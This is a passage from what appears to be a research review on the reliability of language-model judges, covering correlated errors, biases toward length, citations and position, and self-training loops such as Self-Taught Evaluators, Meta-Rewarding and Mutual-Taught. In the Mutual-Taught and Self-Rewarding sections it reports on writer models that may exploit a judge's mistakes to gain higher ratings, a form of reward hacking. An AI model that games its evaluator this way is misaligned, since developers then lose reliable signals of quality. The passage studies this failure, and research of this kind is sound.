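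Agreement is a worse guide to correctness on harder questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs by 53 students, who drew 50 samples per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the largest model gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples on 77% of questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smallest model reached that level of agreement on only 50% of questions, and 50% of those answers were wrong. The middle model did best, with 36% to 43% wrong. A smaller test of Claude models showed a similar pattern, with 43% wrong for Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. Ding notes that a few questions may have faulty answer keys, which would inflate all these rates. Agreement still weakly predicted correctness in every comparison in the main study.

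Some of that agreement depended on the position of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the content of the majority answer stayed the same on only 35% of them for the middle model and 56% for the largest. Reordering the options is the multiple-choice version of the swap filter, so it would expose some errors that repeated sampling misses.

Judges usually write reasoning before a verdict, and reasoning makes errors both rarer and more repetitive. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning from the same weights. Eight samples per problem gave an estimate of how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide:

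| Questions | 8B model, no reasoning | 8B model, reasoning | 32B model, no reasoning | 32B model, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 (open answers) | 38% | 51% | 30% | 49% |
| AIME (open answers) | 14% | 26% | 10% | 19% |
| AMC (open answers) | 22% | 25% | 16% | 59% |
| GPQA Diamond (4 options) | 65% | 77% | 61% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 60% | 75% | 59% | 77% |

The rate rose in all ten comparisons, although some used few problems, especially on AMC. On the same tests, reasoning cut the share of problems that a model got mostly wrong from 37% to 14%. So the number of repeated errors can fall a good deal as models improve, but repeated errors, which a filter lets through, tend to make up a larger fraction of the errors that remain.

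More samples don't help much with errors like these. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated a model that has a fixed preference among the answers to each question and draws every sample independently. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in wrong majorities on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME competition mathematics. For five open-weight models, it reproduced nearly all of it. The worked example with 100 pairs also assumed that each pair has its own fixed chance of a right verdict, and these results suggest that this is a fair approximation. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), Althoubi reports that voting lowered accuracy on most GPQA Diamond problems for two small models, 57% for one and 66% for the other.

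### From exam answers to verdicts

In one respect, these figures understate the problem for a judge. If a model answers an exam question correctly in 40% of samples, the correct answer can still win a vote when the wrong answers differ from one another. A judge choosing between two answers has only one possible wrong verdict, so all its errors count toward that verdict, and a correct verdict given in 40% of samples would usually lose.

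But the errors of real judges may repeat less than those of exam-takers. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models compare good and bad search results. Most of their errors were ties, or preferences that flipped when the two passages were swapped. When a judge named a winner, it was right at least 85% of the time. A swap filter would remove the flips, and discarding ties would remove most of the other errors. This is the best evidence in the judges' favour, though judging whether a passage is relevant is a narrow task, and many training recipes don't let the judge declare a tie.

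### Errors that different models share

A developer could take verdicts from several models instead of sampling one judge repeatedly. This helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. Across 71 models on the first, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. Across 349 models on the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, as did accurate models, even those with different makers and designs. Kim and colleagues describe concurrent work by Goel and colleagues (2025), who used a measure that also accounts for the models' probabilities and likewise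 found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong options are attractive to every model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, it used the other 36 to estimate how attractive each wrong answer was. The remaining agreement averaged about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The correction helps explain why models fail together, but it matters less to a developer filtering labels, because when every judge picks the same wrong option, the label is wrong whatever the reason.

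Tan and colleagues report a much lower overlap. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the larger Llama model got right. A second model can therefore reveal many of the first model's self-consistent errors, mainly by answering correctly where the first is wrong.

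Very large panels of models rarely all choose the same wrong exam answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models got 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong, but all chose the same wrong option on only one. They could give different wrong answers because the questions had ten options. With two options, they would have agreed on the wrong answer to all 160.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the effect on judges that compare pairs. They express a panel's worth as a number of independent votes:

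effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. ρ is 0 if the errors are unrelated, in which case every vote counts in full, and 1 if the judges always fail on the same pairs, in which case the whole panel counts as one vote. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21, so they counted as about 3.5 votes.

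The strongest judges did worse on this measure. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three judges equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company. Adding five small open judges to a panel of six frontier judges raised the panel from 1.9 to 3.8 independent votes and the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%, so the panel with the most independent votes did not produce the most accurate labels.

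*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of what a unanimity filter would keep. Nine judges from seven model families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The panel's majority was right on 72% of all items and on 90.9% of the 319 items where all nine judges agreed, so keeping only those 319 would cut the rate of wrong labels from 28% to about 9%. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of the items they all agreed on. Kohli drew equal shares of items on which people disagreed little, moderately and a lot, so some of the errors on the most disputed items may be defensible readings.

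Using a different kind of model does not guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with cheaper decision models on scoring tasks. In 73 of the 84 cases where one decision model was confidently wrong, the median score of three language models repeated its wrong answer. For a developer using a consensus filter, a unanimous panel is better evidence than one judge's unanimous samples, but much weaker than the number of judges suggests. Finding out whether panels slow drift during training would require a training experiment.

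### Biases that move with the answer

Agreement also hides biases towards features of an answer that are unrelated to its quality. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired right answers with wrong ones that had some appealing feature, such as an invented citation, and counted how often three judges still chose the right answer. For position bias, they counted how often the verdict stayed the same after the answers swapped places.

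| Feature | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B | Can a swap expose the bias? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greater length | 94.0% right | 95.0% right | 76.4% right | No |
| Professional formatting | 97.6% right | 95.2% right | 91.2% right | No |
| Assertive wording | 99.0% right | 92.4% right | 92.8% right | No |
| Invented citations | 78.8% right | 71.2% right | 51.0% right | No |
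| Place in the prompt | 87.4% unchanged | 80.0% unchanged | 83.7% unchanged | Yes |

Swapping the order of two answers exposes only position bias, because each answer keeps its length, formatting, wording and citations. If a judge prefers an answer that recommends using boiling water on a wool jumper because that answer is longer, it will prefer it in both orders.

A wrong verdict in this test might reflect ignorance rather than bias, since Yin and colleagues don't report how accurately the judges assessed the same answers without the added features. But the citation and assertive-wording tests draw on the same collection of factual questions. Claude was right on 99% of the assertive cases and 79% of those with citations, and Gemma on 93% and 51%, so the citations probably account for most of the difference in accuracy. Because the judges gave one verdict per case at temperature 0, the results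 don't directly show how often a bias would remain after a vote among varied samples.

A judge's preference for its own text is harder to establish, because a good model's answers may deserve to win. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove this difficulty by comparing answers whose quality scores were no more than 0.25 apart on a ten-point scale. They tested 20 models, counted how often each picked its own answer, and subtracted a baseline taken from comparisons between other models' answers. More capable models were often no fairer than weaker ones, and sometimes less fair. However, the quality scores came from two other AI judges, and any preference they share with a tested model would distort the matching.

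*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style from the comparison and reached a different result. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and all ten then scored every selection three times on a seven-point scale. Several judges seemed to favour their own selections, with GPT-5.5 scoring its own 0.86 points higher than others'. But the average self-preference fell to 0.003 points after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and dropped two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. Telling a judge that a selection was its own, truthfully or not, still raised the score by 0.29 to 0.57 points compared with telling it that another model had made the selection. Averaging over repeated scores did not remove this label effect.

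Judges may favour text in a familiar style. The two studies do not rule this out, and Chae and colleagues' design could not detect it. In many self-training recipes, one model writes both answers, so a preference for that model's text would not favour either. Length and formatting would still matter, because they can differ between the two answers.

### One false note in the prompt

Brown and colleagues show that a judge can fail even when it has gathered the right evidence. Their judges evaluated the work of AI agents and could check it with tools, for example by querying a database that an agent had moved. Automatic checks supplied the true result. Each of four judges assessed every case three times without a note and three times with a note saying that an expert had already reached the opposite conclusion. In the worst combination of judge and dataset, the note overturned about 40% of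 the majority verdicts that had been correct without it, so taking the majority of three samples did not remove the effect.

In 67% of one Claude judge's harmful reversals and 75% of the other's, the judge investigated, wrote down the correct conclusion, and then gave the verdict in the note instead. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived but still gave the agent a failing verdict. Notes claiming that the work had a fault shifted verdicts far more than notes asking the judge to check for one. Even a remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

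This bias goes away when the note is deleted, unlike confirmation across rounds, which changes the judge's weights. But the bias could lead to such confirmation if a developer showed the judge an earlier verdict while it was labelling training data. The new verdicts might then agree with the earlier one because the judge had seen it, pass a self-agreement filter, and enter training. Brown and colleagues didn't train their judges, so this remains a conjecture.

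### What a fixed judge leaves open

If a judge favours boiling water for the wool jumper in 19 of 20 samples, a developer can't tell from those verdicts alone whether it started out that way or became surer through self-training. The developer would also need the seed model's verdicts on the same pair. The current verdicts also can't be used to tell whether another round would reinforce the mistake or correct it.

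Comparing weaker models with stronger ones is a poor substitute for following one judge through training, because the models differ in much more than accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found that, across their panels, the more accurate frontier judges shared more of their errors. But when they fine-tuned three small open models with reinforcement learning, average accuracy rose slightly, from 61.3% to 62.0%, while the correlation between errors fell from 0.17 to 0.15. Training can also make a judge worse in ways its starting point doesn't predict, as when biases grew during Meta-Rewarding. Testing the third and fourth premises, that training makes a judge more confident in its errors and that the more confident judge passes them on, requires measuring one judge on the same cases before and after each round.

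## Experiments with answer pairs whose ranking is known in advance

Self-training is most likely to work with constructed labels, because a judge that consistently votes for the wrong answer cannot make that answer the training label. If a judge still picks up errors over several rounds, they must come from the way the pairs were constructed, from the reasoning that accompanies the verdicts, or from training itself.

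### Self-Taught Evaluators, round by round

Wang and colleagues started from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They took 20,582 prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, choosing ones that another model, Mixtral, had classed as reasoning. Mixtral also wrote both answers to each prompt. Each round followed the steps of the wool jumper example.

The judge was tested on three sets of answer pairs with external labels. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs in four categories: ordinary chat, a harder set called Chat Hard, safety, and reasoning. MT-Bench records which of two answers people preferred, and HelpSteer2 contains people's ratings of answers.

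| Judge | RewardBench overall | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | MT-Bench | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed model | 75.4 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 65.5 |
| Round 1 | 83.9 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 | 79.0 | 68.4 |
| Round 2 | 86.0 | 75.4 | 89.5 | 81.7 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| Round 3 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 | 78.9 | 70.8 |
| Round 4 | 87.7 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 82.2 | 77.5 | 71.4 |
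| Round 5 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 | 78.9 | 71.0 |

The largest gain came in round 1, when Llama trained on Mixtral's verdicts. Llama began labelling its own data only in round 2, so 8.5 of the 12.9 points gained on RewardBench came from imitating another model's judgments rather than from self-training. When Llama wrote and judged the pairs itself, one round of training still raised its score by 6 points, to 81.4.

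The later rounds raised the overall score by 4.4 points, mostly through gains in Chat Hard. That category rose from 69.0 to 84.2, which accounts for 3.8 of the points because each trained judge's overall score is the average of its four category scores. The Reasoning score peaked at 83.9 in round 3 and ended at 81.0, below its level after round 1, even though every training prompt came from the reasoning class.

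That fall may not be drift. When Wang and colleagues ran the loop with human labels from HelpSteer2 instead of constructed ones, the reasoning score also peaked in round 3 (87.8) and fell in round 4 (85.1). The cause is therefore probably not specific to constructed labels, and with one run of each, the pattern could be noise.

In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether extra training rounds help more than extra data in a single round. Their judge writes an evaluation plan before comparing the answers. One round on 5,000 constructed pairs gave a RewardBench score of 92.3, and one round on 22,000 gave 92.5. Splitting the same 22,000 pairs over two rounds, so that the improved judge wrote the reasoning for the second batch, gave 93.9. This single comparison suggests that better reasoning from a better judge raised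 the score more than a fourfold increase in data did.

### Why RewardBench rose and MT-Bench barely moved

Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 77.8% to 78.9%. The trained judges' scores ranged from 77.5% to 79.0% with no trend, so the gain is within the variation between rounds. On RewardBench, the same judges improved every round.

This is partly because Chat Hard resembles the training data. According to *RewardBench* (2024), 226 of its 456 pairs come from two collections in which the worse answer responds to a closely related instruction, much like the tablecloth answer to the jumper question. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), which introduced these collections, explains that in one of them a weaker model writes the right answer and a stronger model writes the wrong one, so the wrong one tends to look better. Several judges did worse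 than chance on the adversarial pairs, so the weakness was real, and the training removed much of it.

It was also the weakness that the constructed pairs target. A judge could do well on such pairs by learning to check whether an answer addresses the question. It would then reject the boiling-water answer for being about a tablecloth, without learning that boiling water ruins wool. After four rounds, the judge trained on human labels scored lower on Chat Hard than the one trained on constructed labels (77.2 against 80.3) but higher on reasoning (85.1 against 82.2).

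The resemblance can't be the full explanation, though, because the choice of prompts evidently matters as well as the way the worse answers are written. When Wang and colleagues trained a judge on WildChat coding prompts, its Chat Hard score was 55.9, slightly below the seed model's.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in a later experiment, *J1*. They used reinforcement learning to train a 70-billion-parameter judge on 17,000 WildChat pairs of the same kind and 5,000 mathematics pairs with known answers. Its score rose from 85.4 to 93.3 on RewardBench and from 65.7 to 72.9 on pairs where one answer was verifiably right, but only from 65.9 to 66.3 on 10,200 pairs labelled according to people's preferences. The RewardBench score is somewhat inflated because they used that benchmark to choose which version of the judge to keep.

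Judges may have little room to improve on human preferences, because people disagree with each other and some of their votes reflect taste. The best of the judges that Whitehouse and colleagues compared, including one trained on 237,000 preference pairs, reached only 68.3 on human preference pairs. Still, the smaller J1 judge improved from 56.4 to 60.3 on those pairs, and Wang and colleagues' judge gained 5.5 points on HelpSteer2, where the labels are also human, so constructed pairs can teach a judge something about what people value.

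The most plausible explanation is that these judges got better at finding definite faults, which helps little when both answers are acceptable. Even on definite faults, the improvement was uneven. Saha and colleagues compared a later Self-Taught Evaluator with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model of the same size that had not been trained as a judge. The evaluator scored much higher on RM-Bench (73.6 against 64.9), which tests for subtle errors and misleading style, but no higher on JudgeBench (48.3 against 50.3), which has 350 hard pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. J1 did improve on JudgeBench, from 48.6 to 60.0, perhaps because the mathematics pairs it was trained on contained real mistakes in reasoning.

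### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A judge that does worse than chance can still usually pass a filter that keeps any one verdict matching the constructed label. If the judge is right about a pair in only 20% of samples, the chance that at least one of 15 verdicts matches is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. On average, three of the 15 will match. The one kept for training might be based on the fact that heat shrinks wool, or on the cold-water answer being shorter.

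For the same reason, the retained share is almost useless for assessing this kind of judge. Raising its accuracy on a pair from 20% to 90% raises the chance of keeping the pair from 96% to nearly 100%. A developer could require at least 8 of the 15 verdicts to match the known ranking, and a judge would then keep only 0.4% of the pairs on which it is right 20% of the time. But that rule would also discard the pairs the judge could learn the most from.

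Lin and colleagues show an example that passed the filter even though their judge of answers about images gave a wrong reason for the right verdict. A picture shows a long number, and one answer copies it with an extra digit. The judge chose the other answer, which was correct, but praised it for describing the font and layout and did not mention the extra digit.

Model judges often support correct verdicts with flawed critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared critiques written by models with critiques written by people. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small model trained as a judge. When the models solved mathematics problems, they almost never reached a right answer by invalid reasoning, because a mathematics problem has many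 possible wrong answers, while a judge has only two verdicts to choose from.

Training on verdicts alone can increase the share of right verdicts reached for the wrong reasons. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whenever its verdict matched the label. Its accuracy on a set of human preferences rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its right verdicts with the wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, that share stayed about level (45.8% before, 44.6% after). These rates are probably too high, because Gemini 3 Pro graded the reasons against a single explanation it had written for each pair, so a sound reason missing from that explanation would count as wrong.

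A judge's reasons may matter even when its verdict is right. Lai and colleagues compared two judges with nearly the same accuracy, one of which gave wrong reasons for 59% of its right verdicts and the other for 40%. They used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily under both, but the quality of the model's answers collapsed under the judge with worse reasons and kept improving under the other. The judges also differed in other ways, so this result is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the worry that a judge which is right for superficial reasons will reward superficial improvements.

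Bad reasoning can also perpetuate an error in a self-training loop, even when every label is correct. A judge that learns to justify its verdicts by answer length will do so more often in the next round, and many of those verdicts will still match the label.

Lai and colleagues reduced the problem by rewarding a model only when both its verdict and its reasons were right. That lowered the share of wrong reasons in the larger model to 29.2% and raised its accuracy slightly, to 76.3%. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a similar rule that multiplies a score for the reasons by a score for the verdict. Both remedies need explanations from people or a stronger model, and the original method was designed to work without such outside supervision.

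### A vision judge that continues from its own weights

Wang and colleagues restart from the seed model, so their judge inherits little from the previous one. The labels come from how the pairs are constructed, and the previous judge affects only which pairs are kept and what reasoning accompanies them. If round 1 taught the judge to prefer long answers and the round 2 examples did not, the restarted judge would lose that preference.

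Lin and colleagues' judge kept its weights from round to round, so it could have kept that preference too, but it did not have to relearn everything from each new batch. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' image classifiers did better when they kept earlier weights, and Saha and colleagues' judge also improved without restarting. Restarting is a sensible precaution against accumulated errors, but it also discards useful learning. The two judges differ too much in other ways for a comparison of their scores to show which approach is safer.

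The vision judge began as Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. Its spoiled captions and voted short answers came from about 100,000 prompts, and each pair had to pass the filter in both orders. Lin and colleagues tested the judge from each round on VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench overall | Its hallucination pairs | Multimodal RewardBench overall | Its safety pairs |
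| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed model | 0.383 | 0.304 | 0.499 | 0.317 |
| Round 1 | 0.452 | 0.362 | 0.519 | 0.289 |
| Round 2 | 0.521 | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.304 |
| Round 3 | 0.488 | 0.426 | 0.538 | 0.307 |
| Round 4 | 0.538 | 0.514 | 0.539 | 0.329 |

The improvement on VL-RewardBench is large, though the paper's abstract gives the final figure as 0.51. The dip in round 3 came mostly from the hallucination pairs, where one answer describes something that isn't in the picture. Scores on the other benchmark rose in the same round, so the dip looks more like instability in one skill than a general decline. Lin and colleagues trained without human preferences, but they used labelled pairs to decide when to stop, ending training once benchmark scores levelled off.

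The judge's safety score hardly changed, staying at around 0.3. Random guessing between two answers would score about 0.5, so the judge was either systematically wrong about safety or often failed to give a usable verdict. Lin and colleagues attribute the lack of progress to how they constructed the answer pairs, which never produced harmful or biased answers for the judge to reject.

The "general" score on Multimodal RewardBench barely changed over four rounds, from 0.590 to 0.591, but this average masked a decline on one of the two collections it combines. Correctness rose from 0.54 to 0.64 on VisitBench and fell from 0.58 to 0.52 on NoCaps, a set of image captions. As a possible explanation, Lin and colleagues suggest that NoCaps has a wider variety of objects than the training pictures, though this would explain a lack of improvement better than a decline.

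### What the rising retained share means

The retained share rose from 19% for the seed model to 43% by round 4. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the judge was improving, and they may well be right. But if some labels are wrong, training that confirms the judge's errors would produce the same figures.

Suppose that 80 of 100 pairs are labelled correctly and 20 are labelled wrongly because the model misread the image the same way each time. The seed judge keeps 15 of the correctly labelled pairs and 4 of the wrongly labelled ones, or 19% of the total. If training makes it read images more accurately, it might later keep 41 correct and 2 wrong. If training reinforces its misreadings, it might keep 29 correct and 14 wrong. Both cases retain 43% of the pairs, but about 5% of the kept labels are wrong in the first and 33% in the second. Checking the voted answers that survive the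 filter against the true answers in the source datasets would distinguish the two cases.

The share of pairs judged correctly in both orders can also rise because the judge has become less sensitive to the order of the answers. Whitehouse and colleagues trained two versions of a small judge, one of which earned a reward only when it was right in both orders. On pairs with a verifiably correct answer, that version was right in both orders 43.9% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the other version. Its accuracy in each single order was slightly lower (58.4% and 58.2%, against 59.2% and 58.4%), so the gain came from its correct verdicts in the two orders falling on the same pairs more often.

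Lin and colleagues' experiment provides some direct evidence of learning. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, the reasoning from later rounds was better in 55% and the reasoning from early rounds in 10%. In one example, which used a picture of a red bus, the round 1 judge preferred the answer that called the bus red, but only because it had more detail, and described the other answer's "blue" as accurate. By round 3, the judge gave the colour as a reason. Twenty examples is a small sample, but the quality of the reasoning is the right thing to measure.

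### Why voted answers beat true answers

Lin and colleagues' voted pairs unexpectedly made a better judge than their pairs based on true answers. The average advantage was 8.6% on the reasoning pairs of VL-RewardBench and 9.5% on the visual questions of Multimodal RewardBench.

Much of the voted set's advantage came from its larger size. The judge began as the same model that had cast the votes, so it unsurprisingly accepted more of the voted pairs in each round and had more examples to train on. When Lin and colleagues cut the voted set to the size of the other set, its advantage shrank but did not disappear.

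For the remaining gap, they suggest that a correct label does not guarantee sound reasoning, as the example of the miscopied number shows, but this is also true of voted pairs. A more specific explanation seems more likely. Using true answers as labels brings in questions that the model usually gets wrong, and on those questions a verdict that matches the label is more often lucky and poorly reasoned. Voting changes the label on these questions or, if no answer is common enough, removes them. The voted set might therefore contain more wrong labels but also more examples whose verdict follows from the reasoning.

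No one has tested that explanation. If it is correct, the true-answer pairs should catch up when the developer can also check the reasoning. The judge's scores improved on benchmarks with outside labels, so the result is not simply the judge confirming its own judgments. It shows that something besides label accuracy matters in a training set, though it comes from one small model on two kinds of question. It doesn't show that a developer who has true answers should ignore them.

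### Treating the newer answer as the better one

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) alternates between training a model that writes answers and a judge that scores them without written reasoning. The method first uses the judge's scores to improve the writer. The writer's old and new versions then answer the same prompts, and the judge trains on these pairs, with the new version's answer labelled as better.

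The assumption is reasonable as long as the writer is improving. But the writer was trained to get high ratings from the judge, so it may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and the label would then train the judge to treat the exploit as a sign of quality. Shi and colleagues stop if the judge prefers the new writer's answers less than 60% of the time, and they drop any pair in which the judge scores the new answer far below the old one. Both safeguards rely on the judge's own ratings, which may contain the mistakes the writer exploits.

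The stopping rule was tested by training the writer for four smaller rounds and scoring it on AlpacaEval-2, where GPT-4 compares the writer's answers with a fixed set.

| Round | Judge prefers the new writer's answers | AlpacaEval-2 score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7 |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0 |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9 |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3 |

In round 4, the judge still preferred the new answer on 57.7% of prompts, although the outside score had fallen by 4.6 points. The assumption that new answers are better had become false on average. The 60% rule would have caught this, but only narrowly, and Shi and colleagues report just one such failure. Even in the good rounds, the judge did not prefer the new answer on about a third of the prompts, so many of the constructed labels were doubtful from the start.

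In the main experiment, the judge's RewardBench average rose from 84.7 to 87.0. The entire gain came from the reasoning category, where its score rose from 86.4 to 95.7, while the changes in the other three categories cancelled out. Shi and colleagues explain that the writer was already strongest at reasoning, so its new answers there made better training data. The improved judge was also more useful for training a different writer, Mistral-7B, which scored 46.8 on AlpacaEval-2 when trained with the improved judge and 42.0 when trained with the original.

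However, it is unclear how much the constructed label contributed. Shi and colleagues tried two alternatives that relied more on the judge's own scores, one of which ignored which answer was newer. Both scored 0.1 to 0.3 points higher on RewardBench and 0.5 to 0.7 points lower on AlpacaEval-2. Their initial judge was already strong, and they warn that a weak judge's scores would be less reliable.

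### Which blind spots the construction corrects, and which it adds

A constructed label can correct a judge's blind spot if the constructed answers contain the relevant flaw and the judge is right at least occasionally. A judge that is wrong in 19 of 20 samples still has a 54% chance of producing at least one verdict that matches the label in 15 tries. If the judge is right only once in 100 samples, the chance falls to 14%, and the developer would need to sample many more verdicts to get a match as reliably. The improvement on Chat Hard is the clearest case of a correction that a vote could not have made.

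It is harder to predict whether training will help a judge detect flaws that the construction never produces. The vision judge made no real progress on safety, but Wang and colleagues' judge rose from 69.2 to 91.5 on safety after training only on reasoning prompts. The seed model may already have had the knowledge to identify unsafe answers and needed only to compare answers more carefully. If so, training can help a judge use its existing knowledge, but developers shouldn't count on it to add new knowledge.

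Constructed pairs teach the judge errors when their labels are consistently wrong. Wang and colleagues print a pair in which both answers correctly calculate, in nearly the same words, that 16,200 is 35% more than 12,000. The answer labelled worse was written for an altered question, but that question was so close to the original that the answer was just as good. The judge still preferred one, on the grounds that "percentage difference" is a more precise term than "percentage calculation". Enough examples like this would teach a judge to invent distinctions. Similarly, deliberately spoiled captions teach the judge to trust the original caption even where it is wrong, and answers chosen by vote teach it the seed model's misreadings.

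Restarting from the seed model does not remove these errors, but the rule that produces them stays the same from round to round, so a developer can find them by reading a sample of pairs before training. Mutual-Taught has only part of this advantage, because its labels depend on a writer model that changes with the judge. Schemes such as ConsistRM and Meta-Rewarding have none of it, because their labels come from the judge's own verdicts.

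## Experiments in which the judge's own verdicts supply the labels

A few experiments have measured the same judge before and after training on its own verdicts, so they provide evidence about the last two premises of the argument that such training confirms the judge's errors. Nearly all used some human labels, sometimes more than is apparent from their abstracts.

### A model that scores its own answers

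*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used a single model, Llama 2 70B, both to write answers and to score them. The researchers first fine-tuned it on human-written answers and on 1,630 examples of scoring, selected because their scores ranked the answers as people had. Two rounds of self-training followed. In each, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer out of five three times, and the researchers averaged the three scores. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the model more likely to produce the better text in a pair and less likely to produce the worse one.

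The model's agreement with people's rankings rose from 78.7% before the first round to 80.4% after it and 81.7% after the second. The test set had only 541 answers, so the rise could be noise, but there was no sign of decline. The training pairs favoured top-scoring answers, so a narrower measure is more relevant to the labels. Among answers to which the model gave a perfect score, the share that people had also ranked highest rose from 41.5% to 44.3%, then fell to 43.2%.

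The answers seemed to improve much more. When GPT-4 compared them with GPT-4 Turbo's, their win rate rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Their average length also more than doubled over the two rounds. A judge that favored long answers would produce this pattern, but so would a model that had learned to write the fuller answers people want. Yuan and colleagues do not determine whether the model was exploiting its own scoring.

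This is weak evidence for or against confirmation, because both rounds trained the model only on answers, and its judging changed as a side effect.

### Meta-Rewarding and what one round did to the judge

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training on the judgments themselves. The researchers first tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the human-ranked scoring data from the earlier project. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer 11 times, giving brief reasoning and a score out of five. For each prompt, the researchers selected the answer whose scores varied most. The same model then acted as meta-judge, comparing two of that answer's 11 judgments at a time, in both orders, and chose which was more accurate. The researchers used these choices to calculate an Elo rating for each judgment, then paired the highest-rated and lowest-rated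 judgments for DPO training.

The meta-judge changed drastically between rounds 1 and 2.

| The meta-judge prefers | Round 1 | Round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the judgment with the higher score | 63.0% | 97.7% |
| the judgment in first position, all comparisons | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| the judgment in first position, when the scores differ | 41.1% | 56.2% |
| the judgment in first position, when the scores are equal | 47.8% | 87.8% |

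By round 2, choosing the judgment with the higher score, or the first judgment when the scores were equal, would have predicted most of the meta-judge's choices. This is close to collapse, since the reasoning in the judgments could hardly have affected the outcome. The odds in favour of the higher score rose from about 1.7:1 to about 42:1 after a single round of training.

No training pair contained a meta-judge's verdict. The model was trained only to write certain answers and judgments rather than others, yet the way it compared judgments also changed. The model used the same weights to write answers, judge them, and compare judgments, so training on one task could bias the other two.

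Showing the judgments in both orders gave little protection, because swapping them does not remove a preference for high scores, and that preference carried over into the training pairs. Pairing the best-rated and worst-rated of 11 judgments probably made the preference stronger than the 63% seen in single comparisons.

The judge's mean score for answers from the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds. The judge also began giving scores such as 4.75, although the instructions called for whole points. The rise came only from the meta-judge's bias toward high scores. The answers came from the same model throughout, so they hadn't improved, and the procedure contained no information about the right average score.

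Adding half a point to every score would be harmless because it leaves the ranking unchanged, but scores near the top of a five-point scale have little room to differ. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that the judge became less able to tell answers apart, and that position bias hindered further improvement in round 3. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and in rounds 3 and 4 they trained the model only on answers.

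### Did the judge get better anyway?

The researchers also ran the four rounds without training on judgments, so the effect of judge training can be separated from that of training on answers. They measured the judge's agreement with GPT-4 on 170 pairs of answers and with people on 190 prompts.

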